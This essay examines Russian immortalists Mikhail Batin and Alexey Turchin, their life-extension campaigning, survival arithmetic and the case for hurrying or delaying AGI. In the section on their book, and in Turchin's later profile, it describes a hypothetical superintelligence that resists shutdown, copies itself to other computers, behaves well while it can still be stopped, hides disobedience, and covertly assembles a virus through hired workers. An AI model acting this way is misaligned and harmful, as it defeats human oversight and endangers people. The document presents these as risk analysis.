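# Russian Immortalists Between the Race to Cure Aging and Fear of Unsafe AI

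## The Russian immortalists and why AI mattered to them

The Russian immortalists are a scattered set of activists, writers and researchers, many from Moscow, who believe that science can and should abolish death from aging, so that life has no natural limit. Two of them also thought hard about artificial intelligence. Mikhail Batin, a provincial politician who became a full-time campaigner against aging, and Alexey Turchin, a writer on how humanity might die out, worked together from 2010 at a Moscow charity, the Science for Life Extension foundation. They expected advanced AI to defeat aging and wanted this to happen in their lifetimes, but they also thought it might kill everyone. Their joint book described both outcomes and urged readers to help bring about the defeat of aging.

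### Batin and the foundation

Batin, born in 1972, made his career in Kostroma, a region on the Volga northeast of Moscow. He ran a consulting company, won a seat in the regional parliament in 2004 and chaired the region's trade union federation from 2005 to 2008. In an interview for the longevity news site Lifespan.io, *Mikhail Batin’s Crusade Against Aging*, he traced his interest in aging to 1999, when he was busy with social projects, some of them for gifted children. He told the interviewer that however well such projects went, "frailty, disease, and death await everyone". At about the same time, he was hearing about progress in the biology of aging. He came to see aging as an immense social problem that had begun to look solvable, and thought it self-evident that society should spend heavily on it.

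His reasoning is more political than scientific. He argues that societies already do what they can to prevent other deaths, such as those from cancer or road accidents, and that aging should come first because it kills more people than anything else. In his view, it doesn't come first because people are used to treating death in old age as natural. One could object that a cure for aging is much further off than safer roads. Batin's answer is that this is largely because so few people fund the research. He complained that biologists of aging have to show results before they get money, that funders then discount the results because they come from animals, and that results from humans cost vastly more. His model was Mary Lasker, who campaigned in the United States for cancer funding first and expected the research to follow.

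The sources differ slightly on when the foundation began. Batin told Lifespan.io that in 2007 he created a Society for Life Extension, which organized rallies and petitions and eventually won support from the regional government. The same site's profile, *Mikhail Batin*, dates his founding of the Science for Life Extension Foundation to 2008. *News from Science for Life Extension* (2009), an English version of the foundation's own announcement, describes a charity evening in Moscow on April 17, 2009, held under the slogan "Aging -- not a destiny!", where Batin, the chairman of the board of trustees, told guests about his plans. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* includes an entry for the biophysicist Maria Konovalenko, program coordinator of Batin's foundation, which gives the foundation's main goal as making radical life extension a global initiative. In practice this meant raising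 money for regenerative medicine, gerontology, genetics and neighboring fields.

At one of the scientific conferences the foundation organized, a reporter asked Batin whether he was going against nature, since almost all living organisms age. In *For prolonging life!*, republished by the Russian longevity site Vechnaya Molodost, he seized on the word "almost", arguing that some organisms age extremely slowly, so aging cannot be a universal law. His favorite example seems to have been the naked mole rat, a burrowing rodent. He was also impatient with the pace of medicine. Doctors already prescribe many drugs that might also work as geroprotectors (treatments that slow aging), but hardly anyone has tested them for this in healthy middle-aged people. In *Mikhail Batin and the Open Longevity Project*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, Batin says people should not simply wait for a drug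 company to run the trials.

This kind of campaigning became harder in Russia, where, according to Batin, the authorities began to crush any genuine local initiative. In 2020 he and Anastasia Egorova founded a new organization, Open Longevity, and after the war in Ukraine began they moved to Los Angeles. One of their projects shows how slow direct work on a cure can be. They paid a laboratory in Istanbul for a year of work on combinations of four genes in flies. Breeding the fly lines took much of the effort, and the work stopped when the money ran out.

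Artificial intelligence hardly comes up in that long interview. The closest Batin comes is wishing for a self-learning social network that would get steadily better at convincing people that death is worth fighting. His other reasons for urgency are enough to explain why a technology that promised to speed up all of science would appeal to him. The detailed thinking about AI and most of the fear of it seem to have come from Turchin.

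### Turchin and the transhumanists

Turchin, a Muscovite born in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University. He has been active among Russian transhumanists since 2007, according to *Alexei Turchin*, a biographical page by the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an American religious group that heard him speak in 2019. *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) covers the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then the main academic center for such questions, included the book in its list of publications. In the same year he published *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World") for Russian readers (Turchin, 2008). The Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin* dates his work at the Science for Life Extension foundation from 2010, two years after both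 books appeared.

Meanwhile, Turchin had not given up on living forever. He has an ordered strategy for it, which he labels Plans A to D. Plan A is to defeat aging. Plan B is cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. Plan C is for a person to store enough data about himself for a future AI to reconstruct him, and Turchin founded a startup, Digital Immortality Now, to collect such data. Plan D relies on copies of a person surviving elsewhere in a very large universe. Even the fallbacks depend on technology that nobody yet has, and Plan C assumes a very capable AI.

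Both men were part of a wider circle of transhumanists, an international movement whose members want to transform human nature by technology. In Russia the name covers several groups with different methods. One of them, the Russian Transhumanist Movement, is a formal organization that set up KrioRus, the country's first cryonics company, in 2005. The company's nine founders wanted to have themselves and their relatives frozen. KrioRus stores whole bodies or heads in liquid nitrogen and accepts no legal obligation to revive anyone.

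The Russian immortalists most often claim Nikolai Fedorov as their intellectual ancestor. He was a nineteenth-century Russian ascetic who preached the physical resurrection and eternal life of the dead. Many transhumanists consider him their founding saint, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*. Turchin has turned the idea into a computing project, in which a superintelligent AI would use DNA samples, written records, archaeological data and memories to simulate human history closely enough to recreate every person who ever lived.

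Much of this comes from the activists themselves or from friendly organizations. The best outside account is by Anya Bernstein, a Harvard anthropologist who specializes in religion and secularization. Bernstein, who once played guitar in a Moscow punk band, said the immortalists all seemed like punks to her, and the remark became the headline of Sreda's *Anya Bernstein*. *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein 2015) uses fieldwork on cryonics and on plans to build robotic bodies for "consciousness transfer" to study disputes within the movement. *The Future of Immortality* (Bernstein 2019) covers a wider range of people, including scientists and the owners of a small cryonics company.

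Her article broadly supports the activists' description of themselves, and it features Batin and the groups and technologies they name. But she found a loose movement with competing practices of immortality, whose members disagreed about what an immortal body or person would be. *Freeze, die, come to life* also describes Batin and his fellow transhumanists as trying to contribute to the debate over whether secularism is in decline in Russia, and as being in open conflict with the Orthodox Church. Batin's own remarks fit this. When his interviewer suggested that Soviet atheism might have prepared people to reject death, he thought the idea reasonable and spoke of freedom from the religious thinking that makes death seem normal.

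Her work also complicates the movement's ancestry. Batin likes to cite Alexander Bogdanov, an early Bolshevik and physician who experimented with blood transfusion as a means of rejuvenation in the 1920s and died after an exchange with a student who had tuberculosis. *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, a review of Bernstein's book in The Nation, presents Bogdanov's aim as communist, with comrades exchanging blood so that everyone had an equal share of society's collective health. The wish to reach a cure within one's own lifetime owes little to him.

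In Bernstein's account, these groups argued mainly about bodies, persons and God, not the danger of AI. It would be a mistake to attribute Turchin's worries about AI to Russian transhumanists in general.

### What they meant by advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at the human level. The task that matters to immortalists is research. If a program could do the work of a good biologist, its owners could run thousands of copies day and night, and the shortage of people and money that Batin complained of would begin to ease. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in all intellectual respects.

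An AGI might become far more intelligent than its makers through self-improvement. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so an AGI could do it, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. Nobody can tell from the definition of AGI alone how fast this would happen, or whether it would stall as further gains became harder to find. If it happened fast, the makers might have little time to notice and correct a mistake before the AGI far surpassed them.

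Russian texts often use "friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people, which English writers now usually call "aligned AI". The word "friendly" is a little misleading, because a machine could be polite and helpful for years and still not be friendly in this sense if its goals would turn out badly for people once it had the power to achieve them.

Turchin and Batin also use "global catastrophe" in a stricter sense than ordinary English does, to mean an event that kills all of humanity. English writers call this extinction and treat it as one form of existential risk. Most people would call a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world a global catastrophe, but it would not meet this definition.

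The last term, longevity escape velocity, comes from the study of aging. It is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Take a woman of sixty who can expect to live twenty more years. If medicine adds three months a year, her remaining life expectancy still falls by nine months each year, and she lives about twenty-seven more years. If medicine adds a full year each year, she still has twenty years ahead of her at seventy and at a hundred. A car could still kill her, but aging no longer brings her death any closer. This is why the immortalists cared so much about dates. A person can benefit without living until scientists finish the cure, as long as she lives until they are improving it fast enough. Someone who dies the year before that gets nothing from it.

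### Immortality or global catastrophe

*Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (Batin and Turchin, 2012) combines the two men's subjects. (The publisher's page gives 2012, but the file name of an online copy gives 2013, and later references use either year.) It is a large-format popular book of 263 pages, intended to make people act. Batin and Turchin start from the premise that technology is moving so fast that humanity may have to choose this century between physical immortality and a catastrophe that ends humanity. They hold each reader partly responsible for the outcome and offer practical steps toward extending life and preventing the catastrophe. They treat both as parts of one program because they think a person's immortality depends on civilization surviving.

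The century might bring neither immortality nor catastrophe, with people living somewhat longer and dying as before. Batin and Turchin treat whether anyone will create a self-improving AI as the main question. If someone does, such middle outcomes become less likely, because a machine that far ahead of its makers would probably be able either to solve aging or to destroy them. They think it could do both, and would do one or the other depending on its goals.

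Their chapter on AI explains how an AI's goals could go wrong without anyone intending harm. The main difficulty is a badly specified goal, and their example is a machine told to compute a number. If the number has no last digit, like pi, or if the machine can always become a little surer of its answer by checking again, more computing power always helps. The instruction sets no limit on that power and doesn't mention people. This makes no difference for a weak program, which can only run until someone closes it. A superintelligence could acquire more hardware, then more energy to run it, and then the materials to build both, and people would be in the way or would be materials themselves. The machine would be doing exactly what its makers asked, but their instruction would have left out everything else that humans value and would never have thought to mention.

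Batin and Turchin warn that switching the machine off may not work. In the same example, a machine that is off can't compute digits, so a system good at finding ways to reach its goal will work out that it has to stay on, even if no one programmed it to fear death. A capable system might copy itself to other computers, or behave well for as long as its makers could still stop it. The makers have to notice the danger before the machine is strong enough to resist, but while it is still weak it may look like a success.

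Turchin kept working on this fear for years. In a later profile, proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, he described an AI that pays employees of a DNA-synthesis company to do small jobs, none alarming by itself, and combines the results into a virus. He thought the most dangerous machine would be a superintelligence past its infancy but not yet fully developed, and he was writing it a letter with arguments for sparing humanity. He estimated the chance of turning such a machine friendly at about 1 percent. He speculated that the disaster would most probably not come within a hundred years but could come in as few as ten.

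The profile includes responses to these ideas from two skeptics. Paul Shepherd, founder of the company We Build Bots, thought ten years was unrealistic because AI would need a great deal of human input for a long time. Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, objected that an AI only does what its programmers tell it to do, so if one became destructive, "it's probably not willful". This is a reason not to picture the machine as a villain, and perhaps not to write it letters. It doesn't weaken the book's argument, because the machine that computes a number is following its instructions to the end. Holler added that an AI that disobeys risks being turned off. That is true, but a machine that can foresee this risk also has a reason to hide its disobedience.

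In Batin and Turchin's account, a superintelligence with the right goals would bring a world without death and aging. But the aims of curing aging and making AI safe conflict over how soon to build it. A man of forty who expects to die of old age has a reason to want superintelligence soon, because it is the most powerful means to a cure that he can imagine and every year of waiting lowers his chance of living to see it. He also has a reason to want it late, because its first builders may get the goals wrong, and people can only learn to get them right before it is built. Neither selfishness nor concern for others settles the question, because aging and superintelligence both threaten him and everyone he knows. Batin and Turchin saw the difficulty but still closed their book with an argument against delay.

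## Reaching AGI before aging kills

Five years after that book, its argument against delay reached an academic journal. Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, asked how people now alive could use each stage of AI to live as long as possible. Their co-authors were Sergey Markov, Alisa Zhila of IBM Watson and David Denkenberger of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The case for urgency is spread through the article, but it comes down to this:

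1. Aging kills almost everyone who avoids other causes of death.
2. Human researchers without advanced AI may be too slow to defeat aging for people now alive.
3. AGI, or the superintelligence that would follow it, would defeat aging.
4. So the date of AGI decides which of the people now alive escape death from old age.

The conclusion justifies hurrying only if people can make AGI arrive sooner without making it much more likely to kill them.

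### The two dates

Batin and colleagues consider AGI within two decades and AGI by the end of the century, which they clearly mean as a late arrival. If AGI comes within two decades, they expect most people alive today to use it "for almost indefinite life extension". If it comes late, they expect most to benefit only if society makes a huge effort to use every intermediate life-extension technology to keep them alive until then. The article dates from 2017, so the early case means AGI by 2037. A child born in 2017 would be eighty-three at the end of the century, so if AGI came that late, almost every adult who read the article would die first unless medicine improved a great deal.

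The early date was awkward for a foundation that had spent years promoting research on geroprotectors. Batin and colleagues accept that AGI would find better treatments, so its early arrival would make that research obsolete before it produced results. A donor who felt sure of AGI by 2037 might therefore stop funding geroprotectors. But Batin and colleagues write that "we cannot rely on the early AGI scenario", because AI is hard to predict and its funding and enthusiasm have collapsed before, in slumps known as AI winters. They cite a poll of AI scientists that gave even odds of machines exceeding humans in every task by 2062, and a pessimistic prediction that "narrow" AI, meaning programs that beat people only at specific tasks, might be all we have until 2075.

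Funding geroprotectors is a kind of insurance, though the immortalists don't analyze it that way. The drugs may be the only reason some people live long enough to benefit from AGI if it comes late, but they will have helped little if it comes early. The same money could have gone to making AGI safe, which would help in either case. But someone who thinks both early and late AGI are possible should probably fund some of each.

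### The risk of death by age

Doctors don't usually write "aging" on a death certificate. In the American figures that Batin and colleagues use, heart disease accounts for 23.1 percent of deaths, cancer for 22.5, chronic lung disease for 5.6, stroke for 5.1 and Alzheimer's disease for 3.6. They treat aging as the underlying cause because the risk of each disease climbs steeply with age, and more than three quarters of American deaths come at sixty-five or later. Under the Gompertz law, an adult's risk of dying within the year rises exponentially with age. Batin and colleagues say it doubles every seven years, though eight is another common estimate.

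The risk of death doubles every eight years, which explains why curing one disease at a time achieves so little. If doctors could prevent every cancer death, and cancer caused the same share of deaths at all ages, a person's yearly risk would fall by 22.5 percent, to that of someone about three years younger. Preventing all five groups of deaths would lower it to that of someone about ten and a half years younger. After that many years, the person's risk would be back at its original level and still doubling.

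Batin and colleagues take their doubling rate for the risk of death from the reliability theory of Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, which treats the body like a machine with many spare parts. A young body can lose cells and repair capacity without much effect because other cells take over. Each loss uses up some of the reserve, so the next fault is more likely to be fatal, and the risk compounds rather than rising by a fixed amount each year. Another explanation is that an aging body produces damaged cells faster while its capacity to clear them stays about the same, so damage piles up once clearance nears its limit. Either process can produce a roughly exponential rise. The doubling time of seven or eight years comes from counting deaths, and it is quite different in other species.

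One can then estimate a person's chance of living to see AGI on a given date. Inter Press Service, a news agency, reports that people aged sixty-five worldwide can expect to live eighteen more years. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, this implies a yearly risk of about 0.2 percent at forty, 1 percent at sixty and 5.8 percent at eighty. The chance of surviving *t* more years is exp(−(*h*/*k*)(e^(*kt*) − 1)), where *h* is the current yearly risk and *k*, the growth rate of the risk, is ln 2 / 8, or 0.087. A sixty-year-old's chance of surviving twenty more years is therefore exp(−0.118 × 4.66), or 58 percent.

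| Age now | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 20 years | Alive in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 91% | 52% |
| 60 | 85% | 58% | 3% |
| 80 | 40% | 4% | practically 0 |

These estimates for an average person come from a smooth curve rather than a national life table, and they assume that medicine does not improve. Women and people in rich countries have better odds, and anyone already seriously ill has worse odds. If the risk of death doubled every seven years instead of eight, no entry would change by more than four percentage points.

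How much a person would gain from faster AGI depends on their age. If AGI arrived in ten years rather than twenty and brought a cure for aging, a forty-year-old's chance of living to see it would rise by about six percentage points, a sixty-year-old's by twenty-seven, and an eighty-year-old's by about thirty-five. For the forty-year-old, a delay from twenty years to forty would matter much more than a delay from ten to twenty.

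The table also supports what Batin and colleagues say about the early date. INED's *All countries*, the French demographic institute's summary of United Nations estimates, shows that only about a tenth of the world's population is sixty-five or older. Most people alive in 2017 can therefore expect to be alive in 2037, though they might not all be able to get the treatment.

Batin and colleagues also estimate how long people would live if they didn't age. They take the lowest yearly risk of death in American statistics, 0.000084 for ten-year-old girls, and derive a life expectancy of 5,925 years. This looks like a slip, because a constant yearly risk of 0.000084 gives about 11,900 years. The difference hardly matters, because adults drive, drink and fight more than ten-year-old girls do, so their risk of death would be higher. On any reasonable estimate, people who didn't age would live for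 many centuries, and nearly all the deaths we are used to would stop.

### Whether researchers could manage without AGI

According to Inter Press Service, life expectancy at sixty-five has risen from eleven years in 1950 to eighteen now, or by roughly one month per calendar year. Escape velocity requires twelve months per year. Past progress may be a poor guide to future gains, though, because doctors achieved it mostly by treating diseases one by one, and hardly anyone was trying to slow aging itself.

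Batin and colleagues write that AI was doubling its achievements every year, while the human risk of death doubles only every seven, so the growth of AI might compensate for the growth of the risk. They add that progress in AI could level off and that medicine adopts it slowly. A more basic problem is that a program can get twice as good at recognizing speech without lowering anyone's risk of death. To hold a person's risk steady as he ages, medicine would have to keep cutting the risk at every age by 8 or 9 percent a year, and nobody knows how much AI progress that would take.

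The immortalists put most of their hope for the years before AGI in combinations of geroprotectors. Single drugs lengthen the lives of mice by 10 to 15 percent, and the immortalists guess that people would gain about 5 percent, or four years in eighty. Even that gain would help someone trying to live until AGI. If it gave a sixty-year-old the mortality risk of a fifty-six-year-old, his chance of surviving twenty years would rise from 58 to 68 percent.

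Combinations might do better, but there are very many of them. Ten drugs at a single dose each give 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty give more than a million. With two possible doses of each drug, ten drugs give 59,049. Batin and colleagues compare the search to the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo had learned to look only at promising moves. A neural network trained on past experiments might similarly pick out the combinations worth testing. I think most biologists would find the analogy weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and learn the result at once, whereas a mouse takes two or three years to die of old age. Batin and colleagues also mention that a campaign to test just one combination in mice had failed to raise enough money.

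Commercial drug development is no quicker. Fortune (2024) reports that a new drug takes more than ten years to develop and that over 90 percent of candidates fail. A drug for aging is harder still, because its makers have to design a trial that could show it works. Newer longevity companies have responded by choosing narrower goals. BioAge Labs and Insilico Medicine use AI to look for drugs against particular chronic diseases or biological processes. This makes business sense and may produce useful medicines, but judging by the arithmetic for cancer, treating diseases one at a time is a slow way to reach escape velocity.

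So the second premise is plausible, although it assumes a rate of progress that a single good discovery could change. Batin and colleagues are less convincing about how much the intermediate drugs could do. They hope AI could help "millions or maybe even billions of people" last until a radical cure. About 60 million people die each year, so if everyone gained one year, about 60 million more people would be alive when the cure arrived. Tens of millions is therefore a modest claim, which could hold even if a drug reached only some of the world. For the number to reach a billion, everyone would have to gain about sixteen years.

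### The deaths in a day of delay

The article's best-known figure is 100,000 lives lost for each day's delay in a superintelligence able to reverse aging, which Batin and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the work they cite, does not count daily deaths. Bostrom estimates that if humans could settle our galactic supercluster, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion future people. He concludes that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should nevertheless put safety before speed.

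The number probably comes from another of his works, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, in which a dragon that eats people stands for aging. In the moral at the end he gives the toll of aging as "approximately 70 lives per minute", which makes 100,800 a day. In the story itself, firing the missile at the dragon one week early would save 700,000 people. (The king declines, because a miss would set the project back four years.)

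Current figures for deaths from all causes are higher. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), citing United Nations estimates, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. INED's summary gives 7.7 deaths a year per thousand people in a population of 8.3 billion, which works out to about 175,000 a day. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 170,000. These totals include infant deaths and deaths from accidents and wars, so they don't show that the older figure was wrong. A hundred thousand is 59 percent of today's total, which is if anything low for deaths from aging, given the share of American deaths that occur after sixty-five.

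Getting the cure a day sooner would save the people who would otherwise die on the last day before it reached them, not the people dying today. An estimate of lives lost per day of delay is also right only if a day's delay in AGI delays the cure by a full day. That is true if every later step has to wait for AGI, even if those steps then take twenty years. But researchers can collect patients' data, test biomarkers and build factories before AGI, and if one of those turns out to be the slowest step, getting AGI a day sooner saves nobody.

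The LessWrong forum post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years* does the same calculation per year. It argues that if a cure arriving a year sooner would leave over 60 million more people alive to benefit from it, there is "a serious case" for building the necessary AI as fast as possible. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so this assumes a cure for nearly everything that reaches everyone immediately. The post calls this scenario a big assumption.

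### Whether AGI would bring a cure quickly

The argument now depends on the third premise. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) states it strongly, arguing that a superintelligence would do research better than any human and would therefore quickly develop any technology we can foresee, including the elimination of aging and disease. Batin and colleagues expect AGI to supply "artificial scientists" that form hypotheses, run robotic laboratories and write up the results, and a later superintelligence to solve, perhaps in moments, problems that once took decades.

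But biology may be held back more by a lack of observations than by a lack of intelligence. Their own survey has good examples. The geneticist Craig Venter built a working bacterium with only 473 genes, and his team didn't fully understand what 149 of them did. Biologists have long had a complete map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, yet at the time of the article no simulation reproduced the worm's behavior correctly. A superintelligence might learn much more from the existing data than we do, but it couldn't learn facts that the data don't contain. Finding those facts requires experiments, which are limited by how fast cells divide and animals age.

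Data on human patients are plentiful but often poor. Batin and colleagues point out that hospitals hold masses of heart recordings that aren't labeled with the patient's disease, and that most learning programs need such labels. Getting them might take expensive and possibly harmful experiments. Removing identifying details to protect patients' privacy also removes information that a program could use.

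Trials are the other obstacle, though I think a smaller one than is often claimed. It would take decades to show that a weak drug extends the lives of healthy middle-aged people. At the risks above, about two in a thousand forty-year-olds would die in a year, and a drug that halved the risk would save one of them, too few for a trial to distinguish from luck. Among a thousand eighty-year-olds, the same drug would cut deaths in a year from about fifty-nine to about thirty, and a trial with a thousand people in each group would probably detect this within a year. A drug worth only four years of aging would cut deaths from fifty-nine to forty-two, and the researchers would need more people or more time. So trials are slowest for the modest drugs we have now. If AGI produced something much stronger, its main effect would show up quickly, but checking for side effects would take much longer.

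Batin and colleagues want to shorten the wait for weaker drugs by using biomarkers of aging. These are measurements, such as blood pressure or patterns in a blood test, that would show whether aging has slowed before anybody has died. A good marker should have some causal connection with death, unlike gray hair, which comes with age but can be dyed without making anyone live longer. But researchers can't know that lowering a marker with a new drug lengthens life until they have followed some of the people who took it. The first marker therefore still needs a slow trial, though later drugs of the same kind might not.

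Even a proven treatment has to reach patients. In 1979 an expert system, a program that follows rules written by specialists, diagnosed better than doctors, yet nearly four decades later Batin and colleagues found that most medical software still used extremely simple rules. They blame regulation, insurance and disputes over who bears the risk, and think narrow AI could take decades longer to enter practice than to succeed in the laboratory. Their suggested ways around this include home robots that would automate trials by recording a patient's condition, and biohackers who test treatments on themselves. People close to death may also be more willing to accept an unproven drug, though it would still have to be delivered to a billion people.

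Batin and colleagues also describe a faster route, which avoids most of these objections because it does not rely on ordinary medicine. They suggest that once cell-sized machines exist, injecting a single self-copying one might replace most of the cells in a body within hours or weeks, and the new body would keep repairing itself. Nobody has built such a machine or shown that one could do this safely. An AGI that works with drugs and genes has to wait for experiments on living people. One that works with nanomachines or by copying minds into computers may be very fast, but then the case for a quick cure depends on technologies that may not be feasible. I expect AGI to shorten the search for a cure a great deal and the testing of it rather less, which probably means years between the first AGI and a cure in general use.

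### Uncertain dates and advice by age

Some of the forecasts that Batin and colleagues relied on have held up better than others. Respondents to a poll they cite expected AI to master human language around 2026, and programs now do converse and write fluently. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. Many now expect it within the 2037 window, while others expect it around the middle of the century or later.

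Forecasts for AGI are too spread out for a person to plan around a single date. Suppose he sees a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives in ten years, a 25 percent chance that it takes twenty and a 25 percent chance that it takes forty. If a cure for aging came with AGI, his chance of living to receive it would be 84 percent at age forty, 58 percent at sixty and 21 percent at eighty. If testing and distribution took another ten years, those chances would fall to 70, 35 and 2 percent. For the two older people, a delay after AGI matters as much as a delay before it, and an argument that considers only the date of AGI leaves this out.

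Batin and colleagues have a section on strategies that depend on age, but it doesn't divide people into age groups. They say that the old have the lowest chance of reaching AGI, and that living in a developed country, having money and learning about new treatments early all help. They give everyone the same advice, which is to join patient organizations that fight aging, sign up for cryonics and store personal data. In *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality* (2019), Turchin adds that people should prepare all four of his plans at the same time.

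A forty-year-old will probably be alive in twenty years whatever he does, so ordinary care of his health and support for long-term research suit him well. A few extra years help most at sixty, when the chance of survival is dropping fastest, and a moderately effective geroprotector in the next decade could decide whether a sixty-year-old reaches AGI. An eighty-year-old has the strongest personal reason to want AGI at once. But he has only a 4 percent chance of being alive in twenty years, so hurrying AGI will not save him unless the cure follows almost immediately, and he has to rely mostly on the backups.

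## Why an immortal person needs a surviving civilization

An eighty-year-old who falls back on cryonics or stored data needs humanity to survive long after his death, because otherwise nobody will be left to revive him. In their book's chapter on global risks, Batin and Turchin apply the point to everyone who hopes to live forever. They treat personal immortality and the immortality of civilization as one task at two levels, and they hold that nobody can have the first without the second. Their practical steps toward personal immortality therefore include preventing global catastrophes.

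One can set the argument out like this:

1. A person who lives without limit has to be alive in every future year.
2. A global catastrophe kills everyone alive when it happens.
3. So a person can live without limit only if a global catastrophe never happens.
4. Anyone who wants something has a reason to help bring about whatever it requires.
5. So anyone who wants to live without limit has a selfish reason to help prevent global catastrophes.

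Batin and Turchin define a global catastrophe as one that kills everyone. The weak point in the argument is the claim that wanting immortality gives a person a reason to prevent such a catastrophe. An immortal person also needs the sun to keep shining, but he has no reason to work on that now, because the sun will last for billions of years and he couldn't repair it anyway. Wanting something gives a person a reason to act only if one of its requirements might fail and he could do something about it. Batin and Turchin thought that a catastrophe could well come this century, but it is less clear whether one person could do much to prevent it.

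Their strict definition also makes the requirement look easier to meet than it is. A war that wrecked most factories and hospitals but left a hundred million people alive would not count as a global catastrophe, yet it would kill anyone whose body needed regular repair by advanced medicine. In his 2019 strategy paper, Turchin worries about a wider class of events, including collapses that merely stop technological progress. An immortal person needs civilization to keep working at a high level, which a few surviving villages could not do.

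The selfish conclusion matters because arguments for preventing extinction usually appeal to concern for future generations. Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* for putting safety before speed depends on valuing the enormous number of people who could live later, and many readers care little about them. Someone who expects to be dead by 2100 has no selfish interest in whether anyone is alive in 2200, but someone who expects to still be alive then does.

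### How long a person who doesn't age would live

The longer people live, the more a small yearly risk of catastrophe matters to them. Suppose a person has stopped aging and runs the same risk *p* of dying in every year. His chance of being alive after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Adding up these chances over all future years gives his mean remaining life, which comes to about 1/*p*. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives 1,000 years. (A few very long lives pull the mean up. Half of such people would be dead within 693 years.)

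The formula gives 11,905 years for a yearly risk of 0.0084 percent, but Batin and colleagues gave 5,925. They seem to have halved the correct figure, which gives about 5,952, and then swapped two digits. Turchin repeated their figure in 2019 without showing any working. Halving is wrong because the risk applies each year only to those still alive, so deaths fall as the population shrinks, and more than a third of people live past 11,905 years. Halving would be right if 0.0084 percent of the original population died every year, since everyone would then be dead after 11,905 years and the average person would live half that long.

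Turchin gave a rougher and much lower figure in the comments under his *Immortality Roadmap*, an earlier version of the strategy posted on the LessWrong forum. He thought that without AI, or without uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) or making copies, no method would give a life expectancy above 1,000 years. A commenter traced this number to Aubrey de Grey, the longevity researcher who named escape velocity, and objected that it assumes today's rate of accidents and suicides. Safer cars and better emergency medicine might raise the figure considerably.

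With an added yearly risk *c* of a global catastrophe, the mean remaining life becomes 1/(*p* + *c*), and the chance that the person eventually dies in a catastrophe is *c*/(*p* + *c*). The catastrophe risks in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly risk of global catastrophe | Mean remaining life if other risks are 0.1% a year | Mean remaining life if other risks are 0.0084% a year |
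|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 11,905 years |
| 0.01% | 909 years (9% die in the catastrophe) | 5,435 years (54%) |
| 0.1% | 500 years (50%) | 923 years (92%) |
| 1% | 91 years (91%) | 99 years (99%) |

In the bottom row, cutting every other danger to a twelfth of its size gives the person eight more years. A sixty-year-old today has little reason to notice this. His yearly risk of dying from all the usual causes is about 1 percent, so a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe makes up only about a tenth of his total risk. If medicine abolished aging, the same 0.1 percent would make up half of his risk or more.

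Turchin argues that no physical body can last forever, but that information can, as long as people keep copying it faster than it decays. So he wants a mind in a computer, with backups. Suppose three copies in different cities each have a 1 percent chance of destruction in a given year, and somebody replaces any lost copy at the year's end. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million. But a global catastrophe would destroy all the copies together, however many there were. Nearly all the remaining danger to an uploaded person would therefore come from the danger to civilization. Turchin expects an uploaded person to last as long as civilization does, which he thinks could be billions of years. Batin and colleagues likewise say that merging with AI would amount to practical immortality "if no global risks will happen".

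For a person to live a billion years on average, the yearly risk of catastrophe can be no more than one in a billion. Under any constant risk, however small, everyone eventually dies. Only a risk that keeps falling gives a person some chance of living without limit. If the risk started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every fifty years, for example, the chance that a catastrophe would never happen would be about 93 percent. So an immortal person needs civilization to keep getting safer for as long as he means to live in it.

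### Plans A to D

Turchin's ordered plans for personal immortality came to depend more openly on friendly AI as he revised them. Maria Konovalenko described the first version, a map she had made with Turchin and Batin, in a 2014 article for the technology-ethics think tank IEET. Its Plan A was to defeat aging, replace diseased organs and finally scan the person into a computer. Turchin later renamed Plan A from "Victory on aging" to "To survive until Immortality". He decided the new name was an oxymoron and renamed the plan again, to surviving until friendly AI.

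When a commenter found it strange to assume that people would solve friendly AI before aging, Turchin replied that he wasn't assuming this. He said people need to make enough progress against aging to be alive when friendly AI arrives, which he put, optimistically, between 2050 and 2100. He describes Plan A as a relay race in which each treatment keeps a person alive until the next one is ready.

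By 2019 the race had seven stages. Existing drugs, diets and similar methods might together add less than ten years of life. Treatments that act directly on the mechanisms of aging might add ten to fifty. After those would come a complete halt to aging, then rejuvenation, a new body, implants that link the brain to a computer, and finally uploading. Turchin gives the technologies for radical life extension a 90 percent chance of appearing by 2100, provided that no global catastrophe happens first. He assumes that people are making all the necessary efforts to prevent one. Anyone who thinks those efforts may fail has to reduce the 90 percent, and a one-in-five chance of catastrophe before 2100 would lower it to 72 percent.

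Turchin's backups to Plan A are cryonics, stored data and survival in copies elsewhere. He compares the plans to the safety layers of a nuclear power station, which has ordinary control rods, emergency shutdown rods, a containment building and an exclusion zone. If one layer fails, the next takes over. He advises preparing all the plans at once because a cryonics contract, for example, has to be signed before death.

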